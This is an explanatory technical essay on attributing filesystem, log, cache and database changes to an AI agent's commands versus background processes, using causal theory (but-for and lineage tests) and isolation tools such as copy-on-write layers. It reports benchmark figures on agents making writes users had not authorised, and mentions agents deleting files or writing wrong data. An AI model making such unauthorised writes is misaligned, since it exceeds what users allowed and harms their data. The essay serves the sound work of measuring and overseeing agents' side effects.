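# Telling changes made by an AI agent apart from changes a computer makes on its own

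## What changes on a computer while an agent works, and why

An AI agent is a language model and the program that runs it, which together act on a computer through commands and tools. When a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, for example, the model proposes a command, the program runs it and returns the output to the model, and this repeats until the model stops. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. It uses the term "environment state" for what the commands act on: local files, running processes, and data that outside services hold, such as a remote calendar. On the machine itself, environment state covers everything one can record and compare, down to the attributes of a single file and the rows of a database.

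A snapshot records the state of the environment at one moment. The most direct way to learn what happened to a machine during an agent's session is to compare a snapshot from before the agent's work with one from afterwards. This gives a state diff, which is a list of additions, deletions and modifications. But logs grow, scheduled jobs run and programs refresh their stored data whether or not an agent is at work. A state diff lists these background changes along with the agent's edits and doesn't show which are which.

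A process is a running program. It can write to the disk only by making a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to do something such as open a file or write to one. Processes can start other processes. For example, when an agent runs `npm test`, a shell starts npm (the package manager for JavaScript projects), and npm starts the test runner. Many other processes were already running before the agent started. Some of these are daemons, programs such as a database server or the service that collects log messages, which run permanently in the background and serve other programs.

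Anyone who reads a state diff can make two errors. They can blame the agent for a background change (a false attribution) or dismiss as background a change that the agent caused (a missed change).

Both errors matter because evaluators now measure side effects and rank models by them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agent made a write that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models. The benchmark could count these writes exactly because every call to its office tools specifies the object it changes. A shell command doesn't list everything it changes, so the session record shows `npm test` but not the files that a dozen processes wrote as a result.

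On a real machine, then, some background changes would be wrongly counted as the agent's, and this would affect some models more than others. Background changes accumulate with time, so an agent that takes 24 minutes over a task collects roughly twice as many log lines and timer firings as one that takes 12, and would look more careless for that reason alone. Background changes can also distract the person reading the report. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, described a program that detects intruders by comparing a machine's files with a stored record. They noted that most files are expected to change, and that an administrator is more likely to overlook an important change in a report full of unimportant ones.

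Missed changes are harder to recover from than false attributions, which appear in the report, where somebody can check them. Guo and colleagues list deleted files, wrongly installed packages and incorrect database writes among the harm that an agent's tool calls can do. If a rule classifies such a deletion as "cache noise", the person who could restore the data never sees it.

### Ten changes in twelve minutes

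In an invented session, an agent spends 12 minutes on a Linux virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) fixing a test in a project written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The raw diff would run to thousands of lines, since a single package download can add hundreds of files. Grouping the diff by location reduces it to ten changes.

| No. | What the state diff shows | What did the writing |
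|---|---|---|
| 1 | `src/date.js` modified | an editing command from the agent |
| 2 | `package-lock.json` rewritten | npm, during an install |
| 3 | a test-runner cache created | the test runner |
| 4 | packages added under `~/.npm` | npm, from the network |
| 5 | `/var/log/syslog` longer | the logging daemon |
| 6 | `/var/lib/apt/lists` refreshed | a daily job that a timer started |
| 7 | a PostgreSQL data file modified | the database server, after a test's query |
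| 8 | `/etc/app.conf` rewritten | a sync daemon that runs every ten minutes |
| 9 | new access times on source files | the kernel, when the agent searched those files |
| 10 | `~/.cache/pip` deleted | a command from the agent, to free space |

A real diff contains only the middle column. Even the right-hand column is less conclusive than it appears. The database server wrote the file in change 7 after a query from a test that the agent had started, so whether the agent caused the change depends on what "caused" means.

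### Timestamps

The most common differences between two snapshots are in the times the filesystem records for each file. GNU's *File timestamps* defines three of them. The access time (atime) is when the file was last read, the modification time (mtime) is when it was last written, and the status change time (ctime) is when its attributes, such as permissions, last changed. Writing to a file updates both the mtime and the ctime.

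One action can produce several entries in a diff. According to Debian's *inode(7)* manual page, creating or deleting a file also changes the modification time (mtime) of the directory that contains it. The deletion in change 10 therefore also appears as a new mtime on `~/.cache`. Many editors save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it over the original. If the agent's editing command works that way, change 1 also gives `src` a new mtime and `date.js` a new inode number, which the filesystem uses to identify the file.

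Access times are peculiar in that reading alone can change them. Updating them on every read would turn each read into a write, and Linux by default follows a more economical rule called relatime. The manual page *mount(8)* gives the rule, which has been the default since version 2.6.30 of the kernel. When a process reads a file, the kernel updates the access time only if

- the old access time is earlier than or equal to the file's modification time or change time, or
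- the old access time is more than one day old.

Suppose the agent in the example searches all of `src` at 10:03 and again at 10:08. A version-control program wrote one of the files yesterday evening and nothing has read it since, so its access time is no later than its modification time. The 10:03 search updates the access time, but the 10:08 search doesn't, because the access time is now later than the modification time and only five minutes old. Another file was last edited a week ago, and a developer opened it at nine this morning, so neither search changes its access time. Change 9 therefore covers only some of the files the agent read, and an unchanged access time is no evidence that the agent didn't read a file. A new access time doesn't identify the agent as the reader either, since a backup program or a search indexer would have made the same change.

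The machine's administrator can choose other rules. With the option `noatime`, the kernel never updates access times, and with `strictatime`, it updates them at every read. Under `lazytime`, the kernel keeps new timestamps in memory and may not write them to disk for up to 24 hours. A snapshot that copies the virtual disk from outside could then miss timestamps that a program inside the machine could read.

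Kim and Spafford gave reasons both for and against discarding access times. An administrator might have to hunt for a dangerous change of ownership among thousands of new access times. But they also suggested planting "trap files" that nobody has reason to open, so that a new access time reveals a snooper. Trap files are less reliable under relatime, which can leave a second reading on the same day unrecorded.

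### Caches, logs and lockfiles

Many programs write files for their own use, such as caches, which are stored copies of things the program would otherwise have to download or compute again. In changes 3 and 4, the test runner caches processed source files so that the next run starts faster, and npm caches every package it downloads. The agent did not ask for either change. cli-agent-spec's *Undeclared Filesystem Side Effects*, a design guide for command-line tools that agents use, illustrates the general pattern with made-up commands. One fetches a data schema and leaves a copy under `~/.cache`, one logs in and overwrites a credentials file that another session was using, and one exports a spreadsheet and leaves a temporary file behind. In each case the agent does not know that the file exists or has no reason to look for it.

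Programs also delete old cache entries when space runs short or an expiry date passes, so deletions inside a cache directory are routine on a machine that no agent has used. In change 10, the agent deleted the whole cache of pip, the package installer for Python. This is easy to misread because in a diff it looks much like cleanup by pip itself.

Logs grow by appending. In change 5, the logging daemon added lines to `/var/log/syslog` for every program that reported something in those 12 minutes. Some of the lines may concern commands that the agent ran, while others come from the network service or the job scheduler. The diff has only one entry for the file, so the mixture is visible only in the individual lines. The system also rotates its logs periodically. It renames `syslog` to `syslog.1`, moves each older file up by one number, deletes the oldest and starts an empty file. A comparison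 that matches files by name then shows different contents for every file in the series, though the only new information is what was logged since the last snapshot.

A dependency lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, including the packages that those packages need. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, npm generates this file automatically in any operation that modifies `package.json` or the `node_modules` directory, where the installed packages live. If npm finds a lockfile from version 6 or earlier during an install, it converts the file to the newer format and fetches the missing details from the installed packages or the network registry. An agent that runs `npm install` only so that it can run the tests can therefore rewrite hundreds of lines of `package-lock.json` without choosing any new dependencies. Change 2 is of this kind. It is inside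 the project, next to the file the agent meant to edit, so its location doesn't indicate that a tool produced it.

npm keeps a second, hidden lockfile inside `node_modules`, and it shows that a timestamp can have consequences. npm relies on this file only if its modification time is at least as recent as those of the package folders it lists. If something changes the time on one folder, npm ignores the hidden lockfile and reads the whole directory tree again. Two machines with identical file contents and different timestamps can therefore behave differently at the next install.

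### Timers, daemons and the database server

Change 6 comes from a job that Debian and related versions of Linux use to download package information. Debian's *apt-daily.timer* schedules the job for 06:00 and 18:00 each day and adds a random delay of up to 12 hours to each start, so the job runs once during the day and once overnight. If every moment is equally likely, the chance that it starts during a given 12-minute session is 12/720, or one in sixty. In an evaluation of 2,211 such sessions, it would start in about 37. The package lists change less often, because the usual setting, reproduced in a user's report to Debian (2022), is to refresh them once a day.

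The job's timer makes up for runs it missed while the machine was switched off, so starting a virtual machine for an agent's task can trigger the job. Debian's *Bug#1078166* (2024) reports that the job also sometimes runs while somebody is installing a package. The reporter suspected a command in the installation procedure that reloads the system's service settings, which sometimes seemed to start the job immediately, without its random delay. The thread doesn't establish the cause, but if the reporter is right, an agent that installs a Debian package can trigger a change that looks as if the computer made it on its own.

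The sync daemon behind change 8 is far more regular. It runs every ten minutes, so a 12-minute session always contains at least one run, and a fifth of such sessions contain two. If the daemon writes back the same text each time, the file's timestamps change but its contents stay the same.

Change 7 involves a database server, which changes data in memory first and writes the change to its data files later. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, keeps tables in files of fixed-size pages and works on copies of those pages in memory. PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* describes the checkpoint, the point at which the server writes all changed pages to the data files. A query from the agent's test may change a page at 10:04, and the data file may change only some minutes later. If the second snapshot comes before the checkpoint, the data file looks untouched. Likewise, changes from other programs'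 earlier queries can reach the file during the agent's session.

A query that only reads data can still change a database's files. In *EXPLAIN BUFFERS*, a thread on a PostgreSQL mailing list, Garnashevich asked why a read-only `SELECT` query had changed 44,820 pages. The PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied that the server had been setting hint bits on recently committed rows. A hint bit marks a row so that later readers don't have to look up whether the transaction that wrote it went through. The first reader to reach an unmarked row sets the bit, and the server then treats the page as changed, as Simon Riggs explained in a message quoted by Pflug (2008) in *Re: Hint Bits and Write I/O*. A file comparison can therefore show that a database changed during a session in which every row kept its values, which comparing the rows themselves would confirm.

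### Network content, random names and order

A program may download different files on different days. A project may ask for "version 4 or any later compatible release", and a newer one may come out overnight. The package behind a fixed version number can also disappear. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tested 18,904 versions of apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps that its maintainers build from source. An earlier check had rebuilt all of these versions bit for bit. When the study tried again in an environment close to the original, 15,831 (83.7%) still built at all. Some failures came from missing dependencies or source code, but others came from compilation errors and limits of the build machines, so the remaining 16% does not measure only changes in what could be downloaded. The study also suggests that rebuilds soon after release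 succeed more often because they are more likely to fetch the same dependencies. In a 12-minute session, this affects change 4. The contents of `~/.npm` depend on what the registry offered that morning, so running the same commands next week may leave different files there.

Random identifiers make a diff longer without adding much information. Programs put random characters in the names of temporary files to avoid collisions, and many assign a random ID to each session or build. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of software builds for secure hardware environments, found that compilers also generate such values. When a tool replaces `/tmp/run-a81f` with `/tmp/run-c29d`, a comparison by name reports one deletion and one addition, even if the two directories hold the same files.

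The order of data can also vary between runs. Linux lists the names in a directory in no guaranteed order (*Nix*, 2026), and some programming languages go through their data structures in a random order. Concurrency, meaning several processes or parts of a program running at the same time, can also change the order. If two test workers insert rows into the same table, the first to insert gets the lower row number, and the next run may reverse them. A file counts as modified when a tool rewrites it with the same entries in a new order, and so does a log when the same messages are interleaved differently.

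### Writes by the measuring tool

Taking a snapshot also changes the machine. If the snapshot program stores its record on the disk it is examining, the record appears in the next diff as an added file. If someone logs in over the network to start the program, the system records the login. The program also appears in the list of running processes.

The snapshot program's effect on access times is less obvious. Suppose it reads every file at 10:00 to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. If nothing has read a file since its last edit, this changes the file's access time to 10:00. If the program records the access time before reading the file, the final diff contains a new access time that the program itself caused, and a reader will be inclined to attribute it to the agent. If the program records the access time after reading the file, the relatime rule prevents the agent's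 search at 10:03 from updating the time again, and the diff misses the agent's read. On Linux, a program can avoid both errors by opening files with the `O_NOATIME` flag, which leaves the access time unchanged. Change 9 can appear as it does in the example only if the snapshot program uses that flag or something equivalent.

Hashing a large disk for a snapshot can also take minutes. Other processes keep writing during that time, so the finished snapshot may combine one file as it was at 10:00 with another as it was at 10:02. Guo and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch when a program captures local files and remote services separately, because the result can describe an environment that never existed.

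### How often repeated builds differ

Hardly anyone has counted background changes during agent sessions, but engineers have long studied the related problem of software builds that give different results when repeated. A build turns source code into a finished program through a fixed list of commands, and it is reproducible if repeating it gives a bit-for-bit identical result. No agent makes choices during a build, so any differences come from the machine, the tools or the network. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) divides the causes into uncontrolled inputs, such as the clock, environment variables and the directory where the build runs, and non-determinism inside the build itself.

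The closest match to an agent's session is a container build, in which commands such as `apt-get install` and `pip install` fill a Linux filesystem. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 public code repositories with a Dockerfile, the list of commands for such a build. Of these, 1,123 could build, and Solarin built each one twice from a clean start with the same tools. Only 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Fixing the timestamps that the build tool writes made another 209 identical, but 884 (78.7%) still differed. Solarin then sorted the remaining causes across 954 difference reports, each of which could show several causes.

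| Cause of difference | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and other file metadata | 954 | 100% |
| Formatting or file ordering | 745 | 78.1% |
| System logs | 413 | 43.3% |
| Caches and on-disk databases | 351 | 36.8% |
| Compiled files | 191 | 20.0% |
| Files specific to the application | 124 | 13.0% |
| Random or otherwise non-deterministic data | 90 | 9.4% |
| Package-manager state | 53 | 5.6% |

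The example's diff would contain files like those Solarin names: `/var/log/dpkg.log` among the logs, npm's download cache, and pip's cache in `~/.cache/pip`. Solarin acknowledges that the labels are approximate. Both builds also ran on the same platform, so differences between machines hardly affect the counts.

Rebuilds differ much less often in other collections of software. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) examined 709,816 package builds from Nix, a package manager that fixes each build's inputs and runs it in isolation. Between 69% and 91% of packages came out identical, depending on the year, apart from a dip in 2020. Part of the gap between these figures and Solarin's 2.7% arises because a container image holds many packages, along with the logs and caches of their installation, and one differing byte anywhere makes the whole image count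 as different.

Among 86,317 Nix packages that did differ, the study found a build date in 14.8%, environment variables in 2.2%, random build IDs in 2.2% and details of the machine's operating system in 1.3%. Its four detection rules together accounted for 19.7% of the cases, so about four in five remained unexplained. An update to a single tool can also change what counts as normal variation on a machine. The dip in 2020 came from one pip update that changed how pip compiled Python files, and the share of reproducible Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%.

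Studies using other methods found similar causes. *SoK* (2025), a review of packages in scripting languages, describes a project that traced system calls during the builds of 180 randomly chosen Debian packages. The project found five main causes: timestamps, randomness, file ordering, language settings, and the names of users or machines. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites earlier measurements of Python's public package index, in which timestamps inside the package archives were the main reason for mismatches.

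Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, compared 34,271 published Java files with rebuilt versions and found that 12,283 (35.8%) differed. They had selected releases already known to contain such files, so the figure does not estimate how common the problem is in Java generally. They also warn that carelessly removing harmless differences can hide meaningful ones, such as the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression library in almost all Linux distributions. The modified build script that activated the backdoor was in the official release archives but not in the public source repository.

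These counts apply well to changes 2 to 5, where the same tools write the same kinds of file, but they do not cover changes 6 to 8, because a container build normally runs without a job scheduler, a database server or a sync daemon. How often those act during a session depends on the machine and how its owner configured it.

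## What it means for the agent to have caused a change

"The agent changed this file" can mean that the file would be different if the agent had done nothing, or that one of the agent's own processes wrote it. Usually both are true or both are false. When the agent edits `src/date.js` (change 1), the file would have stayed as it was without the agent, and a process the agent started wrote the new text. When a timer's job refreshes the package lists (change 6), neither is true. In several of the other changes only one is true, and each meaning leads to a different test.

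### The but-for test

According to the but-for test, the agent caused a change if the change would not have happened had the agent done nothing. Courts use the same test to decide whether an act caused an injury, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, point out. To apply it to a state diff, take one unit, such as a file or a database row, and consider three values:

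- *u₀*, its value in the first snapshot
- *u₁*, its value in the second snapshot
- *u\**, the value it would have had at the time of the second snapshot if the agent had issued no commands.

The state diff lists the unit if *u₁* ≠ *u₀*, and the agent caused the change if *u₁* ≠ *u\** as well. This test also covers additions and deletions, because "absent" counts as a value. Researchers who study how to penalise AI systems for side effects call *u\** an inaction baseline. Nobody can observe it directly, because the agent took part in the session.

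Imagining the session without the agent requires a rule about what stays the same. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a causal model to provide one. The model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. Let *A* = 1 if the agent issues its commands and *A* = 0 if it issues none, and let φ be the statement that the change occurred. Then *A* = 1 is a but-for cause of φ if both are true in the actual session and φ becomes false when *A* is set to 0 and the exogenous variables keep their values. On a computer, the exogenous variables include the clock, the packages available in the registry, other users' commands and the output of random number generators.

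It also matters how we imagine the agent coming to be idle. If the agent would have done nothing only because the user had shut the laptop, no timers would have fired either, and the agent would count as the cause of every job scheduled that morning. The philosopher David Lewis ruled out this kind of reasoning in *Causation* (1973). In his account, the imagined history matches the real one until just before the event in question, so the laptop stays open and the timers fire.

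### The lineage test

According to the lineage test, the agent caused a change if it started the process that made the change, directly or through other processes. The agent's family of processes begins with the program that runs the language model and includes every process that a member of the family starts. When the agent runs `npm test`, the family includes the shell, npm and the test runner. The process that made a change is the one whose system call gave the unit its value in the second snapshot, so if several processes wrote the same file, the last one to write it made the change. When the agent's search reads a file and the kernel updates the access time (change 9), the process that read the file is treated as having made the change.

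This test requires no imagined session, but it does require a record of which process made each system call.

The two tests resemble Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production in *Two Concepts of Causation*. An event depends on another if it would not have occurred without it, which is what the but-for test checks. An event produces another if it helps bring it about through a continuous chain of events. The lineage test is a rough test of production, since it follows only one kind of link, a process starting another process. There is little reason to expect either test to be the correct definition. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews six families of theories and finds that none fully reduces causation to something else, though some separate several useful concepts of cause.

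### A database server that writes for the agent

In change 7, a test that the agent started inserts a row at 10:04, and the database server writes the row to its data file at 10:09. The but-for test attributes the row to the agent, because the row would not exist if the agent had not run its test. The lineage test does not, because the server started when the machine booted.

An agent could delete a customer table through the server, and the lineage test would not attribute the deletion to the agent. The best reply to this objection is that the lineage test follows too few links. The test program sent the query to the server, and Hall's notion of production would include that step. The lineage test could therefore be extended to follow messages and files as well as process starts.

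Following every link, however, includes too much. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) treats provenance graphs, which record which processes used and generated which data, as causal models. Tracing all links back from a result finds every actual cause, but also possibly a great many things that made no difference. If five programs sent queries to the server that morning, all five have links to what it wrote afterwards. Cheney adds that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Simple rules for following links run fast, so they can't be expected to give the right answer every time.

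### A cache that a timer was about to refresh

Suppose a timer starts a job at six minutes past every hour. The job downloads a list of software updates unless the stored copy is less than 30 minutes old. At 10:05, the agent runs a command that downloads the list. The job starts at 10:06, finds a fresh copy and exits. The snapshot taken at 10:12 contains the new list.

The lineage test attributes the new list to the agent. The but-for test doesn't, because the job would have downloaded the same list a minute later. But the agent did download it. The but-for test also rules out the job as the cause, since the agent's copy would be there without the job, so under this test nothing seems to have caused the change.

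Philosophers call this pre-emption. In Hall's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but the bottle would have broken without her throw. Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. This handles some cases of pre-emption, but Hall shows that it fails for the bottle, because Billy's rock is on its way until the moment Suzy's hits. The timer's job is like Billy's rock, because it would make up for a failure at any step of the agent's download.

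Halpern's modified definition gives the expected answer. It allows some variables to be frozen at the values they actually had. Let *A* = 1 if the agent downloads the list, *J* = 1 if the job does, and *C* = 1 if the list is new at 10:12. The equations are

- *J* = 1 if *A* = 0, and otherwise *J* = 0
- *C* = 1 if *A* = 1 or *J* = 1, and otherwise *C* = 0.

In the actual session, *A* = 1, *J* = 0 and *C* = 1. Setting *A* to 0 makes *J* equal to 1, so the list is still new. But if *J* is held at 0, setting *A* to 0 leaves the old list in place, which makes the agent a cause. The timer is not a cause, because with *A* = 1 the list is new whether or not the timer fires.

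This works only if somebody recorded that the job downloaded nothing. Halpern and Pearl (2008) point out in *Causes and Explanations* that a model can settle a case of pre-emption only if it has a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the cause. In their example of a shooting, the side the bullet entered from shows who fired it. Here, a record of system calls can show who downloaded the list, which the text of the list can't.

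The result of the plain but-for test is still useful, because anyone asking whether the agent left the machine worse off needs to know that the list would have been there anyway.

The but-for test shows that the agent caused the file's modification time to be 10:05 instead of 10:06, but Hall argues against using such differences to decide what caused the event itself. A gust of wind can slightly change the path of Suzy's rock, but the wind does not break the bottle. Likewise, an agent that slows the machine down so that a backup finishes two seconds late has not made the backup.

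When neither candidate cause comes first, the change is symmetrically overdetermined. Suppose a cleanup daemon deletes old caches whenever the disk is at least 90% full. The disk is at 85%, and the agent's downloads and a nightly backup each add 6 percentage points before the daemon's next check. Either alone would have triggered the cleanup, so neither is a cause under the but-for test. The lineage test doesn't attribute the deletion to the agent either, because the daemon did the deleting. Lewis declined to discuss such cases because he lacked firm intuitions about them. Halpern and Pearl count each contributor as a cause, since the deletion would depend on either one if the other were absent. Under Halpern's later definition, each is part of a cause. That description is more useful to an administrator because it correctly implies that stopping the agent alone would not have saved the caches.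 If the disk had started at 80%, the cleanup would have needed both contributions, and each would have been a but-for cause by itself.

### An edit that a daemon overwrites

At 10:03 the agent changes a port number in `/etc/app.conf`. At 10:07 the sync daemon (change 8) overwrites the file with the central copy, as it does every ten minutes. At 10:12 the text is the same as it was at 10:00, and the same as it would have been without the agent. The diff shows only a new modification time, which is the daemon's change under both tests.

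The file at 10:05 and the file at 10:12 need separate explanations, because the wrong port number was on the disk for four minutes. A service that restarted at 10:05 would have loaded it and might still be using it. Halpern and Hitchcock give a similar example, in which a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. The equations contradict each other if a single variable represents "there is a fire", so each month needs its own variable. For the file at 10:05, both tests point to the agent. If the service is still using the wrong port at 10:12, the but-for test points to the agent for that too, even though the file is back to normal.

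A different kind of sync daemon writes only when it finds a difference. The agent's edit then causes the daemon's write, and the write causes the file to contain the central text at 10:12. By Lewis's rule about chains, the agent's edit caused the file to contain the central text, even though the file would have contained it anyway. Halpern and Pearl reject such chains. In one of their examples, a doctor treats a patient on Monday, so another doctor doesn't treat the patient on Tuesday, when a second dose would have been fatal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's omission, and the omission kept the patient alive. But Monday's treatment did not keep the patient alive, because without it the patient would have been treated on Tuesday and recovered. Comparing the final value with and without the agent, instead of chaining but-for verdicts, avoids this mistake. With this kind of daemon, the agent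 did cause the new modification time, though under the lineage test it still counts as the daemon's change.

### A log rotation that comes late

The machine is scheduled to rotate its logs at 10:10, but the job waits while the processor is busy. The agent is compiling a program, so the rotation doesn't start until 10:14. In the 10:12 snapshot, `syslog.1` still has its old contents. Here *u₁* = *u₀*, so the diff has no entry for the file, but *u₁* ≠ *u\** because the rotation would have happened by then without the agent. Under the but-for test, the agent caused this omission. The lineage test gives no result because there is no write to trace.

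One objection to counting omissions as causes is that there is no end to them. Hall's example is that typing a paper at home depends on no meteorite hitting the house. Comparing the session with one in which the agent does nothing excludes a large group of omissions, the agent's own failures to act. If the agent ignores a disk that is filling up, it didn't cause the disk to fill, because that would have happened without the agent too. But if the agent stops a web server and doesn't restart it, the agent did cause the outage.

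Halpern and Hitchcock further limit which omissions count as causes by considering what is normal. If none of a hospital's 100 doctors treats a patient, only the doctor assigned to that patient counts as a cause of the continuing illness, even though any of them could have provided treatment. This is because the definition allows only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. On a computer, the expected events are mostly scheduled jobs, which are listed in the timers' settings. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that someone could avoid any unwelcome verdict by choosing a different standard of normality. An evaluator can prevent this by writing down the expected jobs before the session.

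In a second snapshot at 10:20, the missing rotation appears, but late. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that burns in June because heavy rain in April prevented it from burning in May. In their analysis, the rain is a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but not of there being a fire. Similarly, the agent caused the logs to rotate at 10:14 instead of 10:10, but it did not cause the rotation itself. The delay put four minutes of log lines in `syslog.1` instead of `syslog`.

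Prevention can also lead to a change that does appear in the diff. Suppose the agent stops a virus scanner at 10:04, and at 10:09 a mail program saves an infected attachment that the scanner would have removed at once. The attachment is there at 10:12 because of the agent, yet no data passed from the agent to the mail program. Hall calls this double prevention, a case of dependence without production. Even a complete record of events would not contain a path from the agent to the attachment, because the link between them is a deletion that never happened.

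### A random name

A command from the agent creates the directory `/tmp/run-c29d`. By both tests, the agent caused the directory and its name, since neither would exist without the command. The agent caused the characters `c29d` even though it did not choose them and would not get them again, because causing something is different from controlling it. For Lewis, someone controls an outcome only if the outcome depends on what they do and what they do depends on which outcome they want. The second condition is not met here, because the agent had no way to ask for a particular name. It is accurate to report that the agent caused the directory to exist and that the last four characters were due to chance. If a second run of the same agent creates `/tmp/run-77b0`, the different name doesn't show that the agent behaved differently.

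The agent can also alter values in changes that other programs make. Suppose a table numbers its rows sequentially. A test run by the agent inserts row 501, so the next order from an unrelated shop program becomes row 502 instead of 501. The shop program would have added its row anyway, so under the but-for test the agent caused the row's number but not the row itself. Under the lineage test, the agent caused neither the row nor its number.

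### A log that grows anyway

In change 5, `/var/log/syslog` gains 40 lines, 15 of them about commands the agent ran. The file would have grown without the agent, but not with exactly these contents, so whether the agent passes the but-for test depends on how one describes the change. Lewis warns about this with the death of Socrates. If Socrates had fled and a lion had eaten him, the death he actually died would not have occurred, but he would still have died. The lineage test attributes all 40 lines to the logging daemon.

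Dividing the file into lines solves most of the problem, because under the but-for test 15 lines are then due to the agent and 25 to the background. But the agent can still change the content of a line that would have appeared anyway. For example, a monitoring program might log a processor load of 85% when it would have logged 6% without the agent, in which case the line is background but the number in it is due to the agent.

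Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a criterion for causal models that also works well for deciding how finely to divide what changed. If the verdict stays the same as more variables are added, that is a strong reason to accept the simpler model. For the log, going from the file to its lines changes the verdict, and going from lines to values changes it again for the monitoring program's entries but not for most others. Purpose also limits how fine the division needs to be, since someone who restores whole files from a backup has no use for verdicts on single characters.

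### Unit, time window and test

The list of software updates shows how much a verdict depends on these choices. In this example, the first snapshot is from 10:00, the agent issues no commands after 10:12, and the timer's job downloads the list again at 11:06.

| Unit | Second snapshot | Did the agent cause it? (but-for) | Did the agent cause it? (lineage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the list | 10:05:30 | yes | yes |
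| Text of the list | 10:12 | no | yes |
| Modification time | 10:12 | yes | yes |
| Text or modification time | 11:12 | no | no |

All the answers correctly describe the same download. Attributing a change therefore requires stating the unit (a file, an attribute, a line or a value), the time window and the test. In Halpern and Pearl's theory, a causal claim is likewise true or false only relative to a model. They consider this an advantage because it focuses debate on which model best represents what people want to know.

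The time window can be too short or too long. If it closes at 10:08, it misses the row that the database server writes to its data file at 10:09. If it stays open until the evening, scheduled jobs will have overwritten some of the agent's changes, and the final snapshot will not show them.

The test for whether an agent caused a change should depend on what the answer is for. Someone repairing a machine or measuring an agent's side effects needs to know what is different because of the agent, which is the but-for question. Someone checking whether an agent wrote only to directories where it had permission needs to know what its processes wrote, even if a timer would have made the same change a minute later.

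## Isolating the agent and fixing the clock, the network and the randomness

Background changes are easier to keep out of a state diff than to recognise afterwards. Isolation separates the agent's processes from the rest of the machine, so other programs' writes go elsewhere. Deterministic execution also holds constant whatever varies between runs, such as the time and the random numbers, so the same commands always leave the same files.

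The simplest form of isolation is to start each session in a fresh container or virtual machine. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and the other processes, while a virtual machine also has its own kernel. Both start from an image, a stored copy of a complete filesystem. The evaluator can leave the job scheduler and the sync daemon out of the image, so that changes 6 and 8 never happen. Starting afresh also prevents leftovers from earlier tasks from affecting the results, which is why Zhong, Liao and colleagues gave every run a new filesystem when they compared coding agents in *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

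### A layer that holds the agent's writes

A copy-on-write layer lets the agent see the whole disk but puts everything it writes in a separate directory. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe `try`, a program that does this on an ordinary Linux machine. In an earlier draft for anonymous reviewers, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, they used the name `ef` for the same program. A user types `try` in front of a command, and the following happens:

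1. `try` creates an empty upper directory. It uses OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel, to combine this with the real disk, which serves as the lower directory. Together they look like one disk.
2. `try` starts the command in a new mount namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the directory tree. Every process that the command starts has the same view.
3. When one of these processes reads a file, OverlayFS looks in the upper directory first and then in the lower one.
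4. When a process changes an existing file, OverlayFS copies the file to the upper directory and the process changes the copy. New files go there too.
5. When a process deletes a file, OverlayFS puts a marker known as a whiteout in the upper directory, which hides the original.
6. When the command finishes, `try` lists what is in the upper directory, and the user applies all of it, some of it or none.

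In the example session, the agent's edit leaves a new copy of `src/date.js` in the upper directory, and its deletion of pip's cache leaves a whiteout. If a copy of pip outside the layer had cleaned up its own cache, the files would have disappeared from the real disk without leaving a whiteout. Where a write ends up shows who made it, so we can use the layer to identify who made change 10 without tracing system calls or comparing two snapshots.

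This is close to the lineage test. The upper directory contains what the agent's family of processes wrote, apart from anything they later deleted or overwrote. The real disk keeps changing much as it would without the agent, so it gives an estimate of *u\**, the value that the but-for test needs. For example, the hourly job skips its download when the list of software updates is fresh. The agent's copy from 10:05 is in the upper directory, where the job can't see it, so the job downloads its own copy at 10:06. At 10:12 both copies exist, and comparing them shows that the list would have been new even without the agent. The estimate is wrong where the agent affects other programs in some other way, such as by keeping the processor so busy that the logs rotate late.

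The layer can also change the outcome. When the sync daemon overwrites `/etc/app.conf` at 10:07, it writes to the real disk, but the agent's processes still read their own edited copy. A service they start at 10:10 would load the wrong port number, which the daemon would already have corrected without the layer. If the user then applies the layer, `try` replaces the daemon's file with the agent's.

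Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 tasks with and without `try`, including scripts that ChatGPT had written, and the checksums of the whole filesystem matched after each task. They compared running times for 20 of the tasks, which took between 1.0 and 8.3 times as long with `try`. The largest slowdowns were for very short commands such as `cp`, with system-call tracing switched on. Much of the added time is fixed setup, and a command that creates no files takes 165 milliseconds in total, which is negligible in a 12-minute session.

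### What the layer mixes in and what it misses

Where each of the ten changes ends up depends on which programs run inside the layer. The table compares a layer over the live machine with a fresh container that has its own database server but no scheduler, sync daemon or logging daemon.

| Change | Layer over the live machine | Fresh container with a layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited source file | in the layer | in the layer |
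| 2–4. Lockfile, test cache, npm packages | in the layer | in the layer |
| 5. System log | on the real disk | does not happen |
| 6. Package lists | on the real disk | does not happen |
| 7. Database file | on the real disk | in the layer |
| 8. Synced configuration | on the real disk | does not happen |
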